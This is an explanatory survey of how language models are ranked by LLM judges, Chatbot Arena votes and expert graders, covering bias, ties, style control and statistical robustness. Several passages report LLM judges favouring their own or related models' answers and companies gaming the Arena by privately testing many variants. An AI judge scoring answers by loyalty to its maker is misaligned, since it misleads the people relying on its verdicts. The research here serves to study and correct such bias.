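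Having judges reason before giving a verdict doesn't reliably reduce their bias toward their own answers. Chen and colleagues found that it made judges less likely to favor their own wrong answers, but when Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test against their baseline, the results were mixed, and some Qwen models became more biased. Dropping every battle that involves the judge's own provider is safer, but in Han and Kim's data it would have removed between 31% and 63% of the battles, depending on the judge.

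Even that may not be enough, because developers often train models on text that other models wrote. If the judge is related to the model that wrote the training text, it may favour a model trained on that text. Li et al. (2026), in *Preference Leakage*, found this bias with several judges and benchmarks, and consider it harder to detect than previously identified biases. A leaderboard can show which company made a model, but the company may not disclose which models wrote the training text.

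Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that judges favoured stories from their own model family only slightly. A judge can also favour models from a company it has no obvious connection with. In Han and Kim's study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored Anthropic's models 0.245 higher than voters did, on a scale where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Han and Kim did not identify the cause.

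### Why a consistent judge can still be wrong

Evaluators often check a judge's reliability by running it again on the same comparisons, and most judges do well. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest score of 0.992, where 1 means perfect repetition, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.988. These two judges also had the worst position bias. A judge that always picked the first answer would repeat its choices perfectly without assessing the answers.

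Swapping the order of the two answers would expose a judge that favors an answer because of its position, but not one that always prefers a confident tone. The second judge would give the same verdicts in every run and in both orders, and it would be wrong whenever the confident answer was worse. Only a comparison with an outside standard, such as human verdicts or known correct answers, can reveal this bias.

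The result then depends on which standard the evaluator chooses. Norman and colleagues tested their 21 judges on MT-Bench, where human experts had chosen the better answer, on JudgeBench, and on RewardBench, a set of 2,981 pairs with one preferred and one rejected answer. Some of the kappas:

| Judge | MT-Bench (rank) | JudgeBench (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) |
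| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.435 (15) | 0.653 (7) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) |

Some of this movement means little, because neighbouring judges on MT-Bench differ by less than 0.01 on average, so a tiny change in score can move a judge several places. The reversal between Llama and Claude Haiku is much too large to explain this way. Llama is slightly better at predicting what experts prefer, but far worse at recognising which answer is correct. An organiser who chose a judge by its MT-Bench score would pick Llama and get a poor judge of mathematics or code.

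Raw agreement can also overstate a judge's reliability. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts on 84.9% of MT-Bench comparisons, yet its kappa is only 0.511. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't be the whole reason, because GPT-4's 85% agreement on the same benchmark, with ties excluded, corresponded to a kappa of about 0.70. Gemini's percentage leaves out comparisons that the experts called a tie, while its kappa seems to include them, so judges are evidently poor at recognising when people see no difference between two answers.

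A judge may also pick the right answer for the wrong reason. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this. A program generates two conversations based on the same documents and puts one flaw into one of them, such as an invented answer or a contradiction of something said earlier. The judge gets credit only if it names the better conversation, the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw. No human has to label the pairs, since the location of the flaw is already known. A second model checks that the flaw is there and that nothing else is wrong.

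Tang and colleagues then fitted Bradley–Terry ratings as if each judge were playing against each pair of conversations, and winning when it got all three parts right. This rates the judges by skill and the pairs by difficulty on one scale. Their 21 judges spanned nearly 1,200 points. At a gap of 1,200, the worst judge would fail about 999 times in 1,000 on a pair that the best judge solves half the time. Weak judges tended to name the same type of flaw repeatedly, whatever the actual flaw was. The order of the judges stayed stable when the researchers relaxed the criterion for a correct answer, which suggests that the strict scoring doesn't explain the differences between them. The test covers deliberately planted flaws, though, and a judge that finds those may still have odd preferences between two sound answers.

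### Five judges and 4,000 human votes

Han and Kim directly tested how much the choice of judge changes a ranking of models, which none of the measurements above shows. They preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses, prompt and analysis before collecting the main results. They took 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles from April to July 2025, covering nine models and 33 of the 36 possible pairings. Five judges compared the same answers that visitors had voted on, with each pair shown in both orders. Han and Kim then fitted one Bradley–Terry ranking to the human votes and one to each judge's verdicts.

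They expected low agreement on single battles (median kappa below 0.6) but similar overall rankings (median Kendall's tau above 0.8), because errors on individual battles should largely cancel out. The median kappa was low, at 0.22, but the median tau was only 0.67.

Nine models form 36 pairs. A tau of 0.89 means that 2 of those pairs are in the opposite order from the voters' ranking, 0.67 means 6, and 0.17 means 15. A random ranking would get 18 wrong on average.

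| Judge | Kappa | Tau | Misordered pairs (of 36) | Same result in both orders | Lean towards own provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | 85.8% | +0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | 83.0% | −0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | 87.6% | +0.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | 89.4% | +0.17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | 78.5% | −0.04 |
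| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 4 | – | – |

The kappas understate how well the judges agree with voters, because Han and Kim removed the battles that voters called a tie, so every tie from a judge counts as a disagreement. If left-hand and right-hand answers won about equally often, Flash-Lite agreed with the voter in roughly 70% of the battles where it chose a winner, and Luna in about 54%.

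Claude Opus 5.5 was the most consistent judge when the answers swapped positions, yet it misordered three times as many pairs as the much smaller Haiku. Voters ranked the older Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine models, while Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 ranked it fourth, which may be self-preference. Han and Kim also suggest that larger models may give correctness more weight than casual voters do, though their data can't settle this. If so, the ranking further from the votes could be the better guide to quality.

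The success of Haiku and Flash-Lite may be partly luck. Both scored Google's and OpenAI's models higher than voters did and Anthropic's lower. But voters had put Google and OpenAI models in the top four places and Anthropic models in the bottom three. A bias in that direction widens the gaps without changing the order, so tau doesn't detect it. On another set of nine models, where these companies ranked differently, the same judges might do much worse.

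This could also help explain why they needed so few verdicts. On 22 of the 23 pairs where the voters had a clear favourite, 25 verdicts from either judge were enough to reproduce the voters' choice reliably. Eight of those 23 pairs needed 50 or more human votes. Extra verdicts reduce random error but not a judge's bias. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, the other judges failed to settle on the voters' favourite in some pairs (6 for Sonnet, 8 for Opus and 16 for Luna).

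Evaluators without human votes often check a result by repeating it with a judge from another company. Han and Kim found that this helps only when one judge is bad. Luna gave a statistically significant result on 14 of the 23 pairs and agreed with the voters on just 7. Requiring Haiku to agree with Luna removed most of the errors, leaving 7 right out of 8, but gave no result for the other 15 pairs. Haiku and Flash-Lite were each right on 22 of the 23 and wrong on the same one, so checking them against each other did not catch the error. Judges tend to disagree with voters in the same cases, which also limits what a panel can add. An evaluator who only sees that two judges agree can't tell whether the second judge has removed errors or added nothing.

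The study tested only nine models and one prompt. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may account for its poor result, and much of the evidence on repeatability depends on Luna. Han and Kim dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing some of the results, citing logistical reasons. They also calculated that random errors could have produced each of the taus, so the rankings alone don't prove that the judges were biased. The judges' tendency to favor particular providers is better evidence of bias.

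The most serious limit is that each battle has only one vote. When a judge disagrees with that vote, the judge may be wrong, or the voter may have been careless or had unusual tastes. Arena's study had the same problem. Even when all twelve of its judges chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Collecting several votes on each battle would show how often people agree with one another, and therefore how much agreement to expect from a judge.

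## Scoring with human votes between two answers

People can compare two answers to almost any request without anyone first writing an answer key or rubric. By January 2024, about 90,000 visitors had cast some 240,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, in more than 100 languages. When LMSYS sorted their requests into 600 topics, the largest topic made up only about 1% of them. A single vote is weak evidence, so the ranking depends heavily on how the site pairs the models, how it combines the votes and which results it publishes.

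### From a request to a rank

Visitors who can't choose between the first two answers can continue the conversation with both models until they prefer one. LMSYS filters out conversations that mention the name of a model or its maker, because the voter may then know which model they are voting for.

The site picks the two models. Random pairing would use many votes on matches with a predictable result, so LMSYS designed a rule that favours the pairs where one more vote would reduce uncertainty most. After n votes on a pair, the gain from the next vote is proportional to 1/√n − 1/√(n + 1), and it is larger for pairs whose results vary more. In a simulation based on 213,576 real votes, estimating the win rates between models to a set precision took 4,400 votes with this rule and 6,800 with random pairing. For the ratings, the reduction was small, from 17,200 votes to 16,400.

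LMSYS weights each vote by the inverse of the probability of drawing that pair, so a vote on a pair that comes up half as often counts twice as much. It does this because one score per model doesn't fit the results of every pairing exactly, so without the weights, the scores would depend on how often each pair came up.

Each rating has a confidence interval, and LMSYS proposed ranking a model as one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology site, reported that in early September 2026 Claude Fable 5 had a rating of 1507 ± 5 from 27,189 votes and Claude Opus 4.6 had 1505 ± 4 from 72,099. The intervals overlap, so under this rule both models rank first. A two-point lead means winning 50.3% of votes between the two models, and confirming it would take roughly 100,000 such votes. Gaps this small are common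 near the top. In mid-November, IT之家 reported that only two points separated seventh place from tenth.

### What voters notice and what they miss

People who vote on answers to their own requests know what they meant, while test suites and LLM judges rely on inferences about it. Their votes can also reflect things that nobody thought to put in a rubric, such as a patronising tone or an answer that is tiresome to read.

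Voters are worse at checking facts. LMSYS had graduate students judge 160 battles from each of two model pairings, using a search engine and spending three to five minutes on each. Voters agreed with the students in 73% to 83% of cases, while the students agreed with each other in 90% for one pairing and 79% for the other. LMSYS attributed most of the difference to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

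Such mistakes can make a strong model's lead look smaller. GPT-4 Turbo won 81% of the visitors' votes against Llama 2 13B, which corresponds to a lead of about 254 rating points. The two students preferred it in 87% and 89% of the same battles, or leads of 329 and 370 points. Random mistakes pull every win rate towards 50% without changing the order of the models, but mistakes that favour one style of writing can change it. Wu and Aji found in *Style Over Substance* that raters judged answers with factual errors more favourably than short or ungrammatical ones.

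The mix of requests also affects a model's rating. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, LMSYS compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on 30 requests from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, but only 53% on film recommendations. An Arena rating averages over whatever visitors ask, and LMSYS expected most visitors to be hobbyists and researchers. A company whose staff ask other things might need a different ranking.

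### Correcting for length and formatting

In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) asked why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low when people's experience suggested otherwise. Part of the answer was that voters respond to long answers and to formatting such as headings, lists and bold text. LMSYS introduced a correction called style control, which adds these features to the Bradley–Terry formula:

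P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − cx))

Here x measures how much longer or more heavily formatted A's answer is than B's, and c is the effect of that difference on the vote. The full version has a separate x and c for each feature. The fit estimates c and the models' strengths together. It can separate them because a model's answer is longer than its opponent's in some battles and shorter in others.

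Suppose A and B are equally strong, c is 0.25, and A's answers are longer by one unit of x. Voters will choose A about 56% of the time, which would give A a 43-point lead without the correction. The correction gives the two models the same rating.

The ranking changed when LMSYS applied style control, but whether it became fairer depends on why long answers win. Style control removes a bias if voters are merely impressed by length, but it also removes credit the model has earned if long answers win because they cover more. When Arena extended the method to emoji and positive tone, it acknowledged a similar problem, that cheerful answers may also tend to be better. Rewriting the same answer at several lengths would be a firmer test of the effect of length, as it would be for LLM judges.

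### What a tie means

Between 30% and 40% of Arena battles end without a winner. Counting each of these draws as half a win for both models treats it as evidence that they are equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues tested that assumption in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025). They went through about 160,000 battles in order, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating them. When they skipped the updates for draws, their predictions improved by an average of 0.5% to 3%, depending on the rating system. Skipping the same number of battles at random made almost no difference. The gain is small. With Bradley–Terry ratings on one of the three datasets, for example, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%.

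Draws were about 37% more likely on the easiest requests and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, while how close the two models' ratings were had little effect. For example, two models that both correctly name the capital of France will tie on that question, even if one is much better on harder questions.

Ties therefore shrink the gaps between ratings. If A wins 70% of the decisive votes against B, it leads by 147 points when there are no ties, by 100 when 30% of all votes are ties, and by 85 when 40% are.

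Voters have also become harder to please. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it rose even among votes by the same person. In 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat, so people were raising their standards but not changing their minds about which model was better. This is a good reason to have people compare answers rather than grade them. But if a leaderboard counts "both are bad" as a tie, the rating gap between two unchanged models will still shrink over time.

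### The best of ten private tests

Careful votes can still produce a misleading leaderboard if companies choose which results to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data from two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also ran 5,800 battles in which they tried to get the anonymous models to identify themselves. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the Arena.

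"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 unreleased variants on the Arena ahead of releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten. Meta's total was 43 when variants on the Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks were included. A company could test many variants privately and publish a score only for the one it released.

Suppose that a company tests ten variants that are exactly equally good. Chance will still give them different ratings, and the highest of the ten is expected to be about 1.5 standard errors too high. For a model that wins about half of 1,000 votes, the standard error is about 11 points, so the best of ten would score about 17 points too high. The same calculation for other numbers, ignoring ties, gives:

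| Equally good variants | Expected excess of the best score (standard errors) | In points, with 1,000 votes each | In points, with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains in a simulation. They gave a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another, which can't both be right, because the gain grows with the number of variants. Arena replied that the result depended on how much the researchers had assumed scores would vary, and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That estimate fits the table well once ties are included. Ties make ratings less variable, so if a third of the battles were ties, the 14 points in the last row would fall to about 12.

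Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to the Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This is true, but a company that can keep the higher score benefits from that noise.

Arena argues more convincingly that this advantage fades as new visitors vote on the released model. The advantage of choosing a variant that voters really prefer doesn't fade, and Arena considers that good because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that developers will instead find the model best suited to the Arena. Arena is right if the chosen variant won because it gave more useful answers. If it won only because it was more flattering or more heavily formatted, choosing it did little more than raise the company's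 rank.

The other main complaint was about unequal sampling. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, while no model from the small company Reka ever appeared in more than 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that it reweights the votes so that this doesn't bias the ratings. Even with reweighting, models that appear more often get narrower intervals, and their makers see more of the requests that visitors type. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%.

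That data can be useful for training. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model would gain in human votes.

Arena and the paper reported similar shares of data going to open models, whose weights anyone can download. Arena gave the share as 40.9%. The published paper gave 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for other open-weight models, a total of 38.6%. The two sides also appeared to disagree here because Arena cited only the fully open-source figure, as 8.8%, as the paper's share for all open models.

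### Llama 4 and the rules that followed

Earlier in April 2025, a Meta model listed on the Arena as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" had caused a separate dispute. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model, optimised for human preference. They released more than 2,000 of its battles for public review, added the downloadable version of Maverick to the Arena, and said they were changing their rules. Visitors may well have preferred the experimental model's answers, but its score did not measure how good the downloadable model was.

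Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a company that wants a score before its model's public release to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. Arena removes the model if they differ. It collects at least 1,000 votes before it lists any model. If those votes came before the release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new ones arrive. Arena has also published a list of retired models since June 2025, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the official list named only 47.

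The new rules do less to limit selection. Companies may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a model before its test is complete. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three private variants at a time. Arena now also has a commercial interest in its relations with AI companies. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

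### How few votes can change first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. Because trying every possible set would take far too long, they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ratings to check the result. Removing two of 57,477 Arena votes made two versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place.

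In both of those votes, the second-placed version had lost to much weaker models, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. Upsets like these have a large effect on the fit. If the formula gives a model a 95% chance of winning, a loss pulls its rating down almost twice as hard as a loss to an equal opponent.

| Dataset | Who judged | Votes removed to change first place | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
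| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | LLM | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Search Arena | Visitors | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | LLM | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's ranking is more robust because it has expert judges and carefully written questions. The gap between its top models may matter more, because MT-Bench had only six models and its top two were GPT-4 and Claude-v1 rather than two versions of the same model. Its ranking was also fairly robust with an LLM as judge, so expert judges can't be the whole explanation.

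The Arena result is a worst case, and losing two votes at random would almost never change the order. The result mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied. Using confidence intervals helps, but Huang and colleagues found that removing a small share of the votes could change even rankings based on those intervals.

People can also manipulate a ranking. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which a few hundred planted votes, among 1.7 million, changed the top ranks. Hiding the models' names gives limited protection, because attackers can often work out which model wrote an answer. Sites can also require accounts, limit how often one person votes and look for unusual voting patterns. LMSYS tested an early filter for such patterns on 25 abnormal users and 25 normal ones. At its stricter setting, the filter caught 13 of the abnormal users and wrongly flagged one normal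 user.

### Experts comparing finished work

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses paid professionals as graders instead of casual visitors. Its tasks come from 44 occupations and take an experienced professional an average of seven hours. Graders from the same occupation receive the request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then rank the pieces and explain their choices. The main score is the share of comparisons in which a model's work beats or ties with a human professional's. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%.

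For each of the 220 public tasks, OpenAI collected three attempts per model and had three experts grade each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so grading one model took more than 1,980 hours of expert time. Chatbot Arena's only expense in collecting votes is running the models.

An expert given an hour can check whether a spreadsheet's formulas work or a legal memo leaves out a relevant risk, but experts still often disagree. Patwardhan and colleagues scored a verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model, 0 if the grader preferred the human and 0.5 for a tie. They measured agreement as one minus the difference between two verdicts, so a win and a tie count as half agreement. Average agreement between experts was 70.8%, compared with 50% for graders who pick a winner by tossing a coin. When other experts reviewed work by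 GPT-5 that had lost to a human's, they preferred the model's work in about 23% of their ratings.

Presentation affected the experts too. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work carefully, especially the formatting, raised its win rate by five percentage points. This is less clearly a bias than it would be in a chat, because formatting errors such as text running off a slide make the work itself worse. The experts could also sometimes guess who had done the work, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name and OpenAI's models often used em dashes.

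OpenAI also trained an automatic grader, based on GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, only about five points less than the experts agreed with each other. But the grader did worse on OpenAI's own stronger models, which may be due to self-preference. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't assess them reliably, and it still recommends human experts. Automatic judging is still attractive because of the savings. Arena now offers rankings by reward models trained on its votes, according to its *Product Changelog*. For GDPval, *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in place of the experts and checked it against two other LLM judges. The three agreed with one another in 72% to 77% of cases, but judges can agree because they make the same mistakes, as Han and Kim found with Arena battles.

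## How far the three methods rank the same models alike

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. They advised measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and comparing all the correlations. Two methods that measure the same trait should agree closely if the scores mostly reflect the traits. If the scores mostly reflect the methods instead, all the scores from one method will resemble each other, even when they are meant to measure different traits.

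Suppose people and an LLM judge both grade a set of answers for accuracy and for clarity. With invented numbers, the table of correlations might look like this:

| | Accuracy, people | Clarity, people | Accuracy, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity, people | 0.30 | | |
| Accuracy, judge | 0.60 | 0.20 | |
| Clarity, judge | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

People's and the judge's scores correlate at 0.60 on accuracy and 0.55 on clarity. Accuracy and clarity scores from the same method correlate less, at 0.30 and 0.35, so these scores cluster by trait. But if the judge's accuracy and clarity scores correlated at 0.85 with each other and at only 0.15 with people's, the judge would in effect be giving one general score for both traits, and a second judge might well give much the same score.

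Studies of language models usually report only the part of such a table that shows how well the methods agree on a single trait, often just "quality".

### Agreement on answers and agreement on models

Suppose people prefer model A to model B in 60% of battles, and a judge agrees with each vote 70% of the time, with random errors. The judge picks A in 70% of the battles that A won and 30% of those it lost, so A gets 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 54%. A still ranks above B, but by a smaller margin, and about 600 verdicts would put the result two standard errors above an even split. If the judge also has a steady bias of 8 points towards B, A gets 46%, and collecting more verdicts won't correct the order.

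A judge that agrees with more of the individual votes can still produce a worse ranking. If people prefer model A to model B in 60% of battles, a judge that matches 85% of the votes, but whose errors all favour B, gives A only 45%. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports controlled experiments in which a judge's skill at picking the better output didn't always match its usefulness for ranking models. It also reports that automatic rankings get much worse when the models are similar in quality, because random errors shrink a lead that is already small. If people prefer A in only 52% of battles, a judge that matches 70% of the votes, with random errors, gives A 50.8%. Detecting that lead takes more than 15,000 verdicts, and a bias of one point reverses it.

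Two rankings can also differ because of how they combine results. In *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) ranked models by ordinary metrics and then by Bradley–Terry ratings built from the same outputs. In each pairwise comparison, the output closer to the correct answer won. On a task where six models rewrote texts to reverse their emotional tone, the strength of the correlation between the two kinds of ranking was 0.89 to 0.94, depending on the metric.

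For nine models that detected toxic comments, the correlation between accuracy and the Bradley–Terry ratings was −0.23. Some models output only 0 or 1 as their confidence, so whenever they were right they beat a model that was also right but output 0.9. After Levtsov and Ustalov rounded every model's confidence to 0 or 1, the correlation rose to 0.93, even though 88% of the comparisons were then ties.

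Pairwise comparison also ignores the size of a mistake. Suppose one model scores 90 on 95 translations and 0 on the other five, while another scores 88 on all 100. The second model has the better average, 88 to 85.5, but loses 95% of the comparisons. Levtsov and Ustalov produced this effect by adding long random strings to 5% of the outputs of some models. Those models fell close to the bottom under two metrics that count edits, while the pairwise ranking stayed largely stable. The average is probably the better guide for translating drug labels, but the win rate may be more useful for brainstorming, where a user can throw away a bad answer.

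### Questions with a right answer

Most evidence that pairwise judging can reproduce a ranking by accuracy comes from questions with known answers. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, took five benchmarks of such questions, removed the options from the multiple-choice ones and had models answer in free text. The judge, a small open model from OpenAI called gpt-oss-20b, compared two answers at a time without the answer key and picked the one it was more confident was correct. Remeli and Hardt fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to these choices and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking by accuracy.

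| Benchmark | Questions | Models | Misordered pairs | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Hard, many subjects | 12 | 4 of 66 | 0.88 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics | 27 | 26 of 351 | 0.85 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17 reasoning tasks | 13 | 6 of 78 | 0.85 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate level | 10 | 4 of 45 | 0.82 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 11 | 11 of 55 | 0.60 |

The average tau is 0.80. The conference slides by Remeli and Hardt give a tau above 0.79 for "all benchmarks", which is true of the average but not of SimpleQA.

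The judge could answer only 4.9% of SimpleQA's questions correctly. When Remeli and Hardt had it mark each answer right or wrong separately, the resulting ranking had 21 pairs of models in the wrong order, compared with 11 when it chose between two answers. Evidently, a judge that can't answer a question can still be somewhat better at picking the more plausible of two answers than at marking one. Comparing pairs worked better for three of the four weak judges they tried. The exception was Google's gemma-3-27b, whose errors in marking single answers happened to line up with the models' accuracy. With a strong judge, OpenAI's o3, marking single answers worked about as well as comparing pairs.

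Remeli and Hardt also tested whether style explained the results. Correcting the ratings for length, headings, bold text, lists and the judge's preference for its own model family barely changed the order. In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness could not decide the winner. Tau was still at least 0.68 when they kept only these comparisons. This means that models that were more accurate overall tended to win even when neither answer was more accurate.

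Part of the reason was echo, the researchers' term for a model failing to stop after its final answer and repeating itself. Less accurate models did this more often. To test whether echo itself affected the judge's choices, Remeli and Hardt added it to answers from BIG-Bench Hard, with o3 as judge. When both answers were correct or both were wrong, the first answer had a 65% chance of winning without added echo, 29% when echo was added to it, and 81% when echo was added to the second answer. When exactly one answer was correct, echo had no clear effect.

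This limits how far the result generalizes. The judge relied on a flaw that happened to correlate with low accuracy and appeared in 65% of the BIG-Bench Hard answers. Among models that all stop when they should, the judge would have to rely on some other cue, which might not correlate with accuracy at all. Remeli and Hardt also prompted the judge to pick the answer more likely to be correct, whereas Chatbot Arena visitors can prefer an answer for any reason. They did not test models trained to win such comparisons. They removed models whose accuracy was within a point of another's, which makes ranking easier, but they report that this had only a limited effect.

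The choice of judge mattered little in this study. Three OpenAI judges of very different strength had average taus between 0.80 and 0.82. On ordinary Arena requests, Han and Kim's five judges ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges and models, but it fits the idea that different judges agree more when a question has a right answer.

A right answer doesn't help every automatic method, though. Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff (2026), in *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?*, had five small models solve 50 statistics problems. Human markers graded each solution from 0 to 5 for correctness, explanation and reasoning. The researchers then scored the same solutions with text metrics and with three of the models acting as judges, which saw a reference solution and used the same rubric as the people. Tau here compares the order of single solutions rather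 than of models:

| Scoring | Tau with human marks |
|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.02 |
| Perplexity (how predictable the text is) | 0.03 |
| SBERT (similarity of meaning) | 0.08 |
| BLEU | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek as judge | 0.30 |
| Mistral as judge | 0.48 |
| LLaMA as judge | 0.54 |

The text metrics were close to useless. The judges did much better, but they scored bad answers too high. In one problem, a gambler starts with $50 and wins or loses $1 on each toss of a fair coin. The probability of reaching $200 before going broke is 0.25. A model set up the wrong process, applied an unsuitable method and got about 0.05. DeepSeek, one of the judges, called this answer "mostly correct" and gave it 3.5 out of 5 on all three criteria.

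The LLaMA and Mistral judges' scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.85, which corresponds to a tau of roughly 0.65 if the scores follow a normal distribution. The two judges therefore agreed somewhat more with each other than with the human markers. Nagarkar and colleagues had trained both on the same textbook problems, which may have led them to make some of the same mistakes. DeepSeek was the worst of the three judges, even though it solved the problems better than the other four models.

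### Health advice and advertising ideas

The clustering by method that Campbell and Fiske warned about is much stronger in a benchmark of health questions from India. For *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2026), Hamna, Bhat and colleagues consulted five civil-society organisations and then paid native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam to write 810 questions, such as whether eating papaya leaves helps against dengue. Three models answered the questions, and 23 native speakers graded the answers for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. Two language models, GPT-4o and the Indian model Sarvam-M, also graded the answers.

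On single answers, the grades of the two judges, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, each correlated with people's grades at only about 0.13, but with each other at about 0.40. For accuracy alone, the correlation was 0.16 between people and GPT-4o, 0.11 between people and Sarvam-M, and 0.37 between the judges. For helpfulness, people's grades had almost no correlation with Sarvam-M's (0.02).

This is partly because the judges gave nearly every answer close to full marks, which leaves little variation to correlate with the workers' grades. The workers' grades varied about four times as much relative to their average, but some of that variation was probably noise, which also lowers a correlation. Their grades don't measure medical truth either, because they rated accuracy by whether the information seemed trustworthy from general knowledge. The benchmark has no reference answers, so there is no way to tell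 from it who was right when a judge and a worker disagreed.

People and judges agreed on the ranking of the three models more than these correlations suggest. By average grade, both broadly placed Qwen3 first, Sarvam-M close behind and Llama 3.1 last. In pairwise comparisons, both again put Llama last, but people preferred Qwen3 to Sarvam-M while GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M, in all three languages. Self-preference can't explain the swap, because Sarvam-M as a judge also chose Qwen3. With only three models, one swapped pair lowers tau to 0.33.

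In advertising, the models were so close that even the human ranking is uncertain. In *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025), 678 marketing professionals made 11,012 comparisons between ideas from 16 models for 100 brands. The top model would beat the bottom one in only 61% of comparisons, a gap of 78 Elo points, compared with 401 in the Arena table of June 2023.

Bhat and colleagues compared the professionals' ranking with those of three LLM judges, found weak and inconsistent correlations, and concluded that automated judges can't replace people. The conclusion may be right, but low correlations are poor evidence for it here. With 16 models spread over 78 points, neighbours are about 5 points apart on average, while each model's rating, based on roughly 1,400 comparisons, has a standard error of about 9 points. A second panel of professionals would probably rank many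 of the models differently too. American participants, for instance, favoured OpenAI's o3, which ranked lower among the British and Australians. The judges' individual biases are better evidence against them, because an agency's ranking would depend on which judge it picked.

### Twenty years of translation contests

Machine translation has the longest record of metrics, LLM judges and people scoring the same systems. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has run a yearly contest since 2006. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems, with human evaluation for 16 language pairs. For most pairs, annotators marked each minor and major error in a translation and then scored the translation from 0 to 100.

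The automatic ranking, AutoRank, usually combined five scores. Two came from LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, prompted with a template called GEMBA. The other three came from MetricX, XCOMET and CometKiwi, smaller models trained to predict human ratings.

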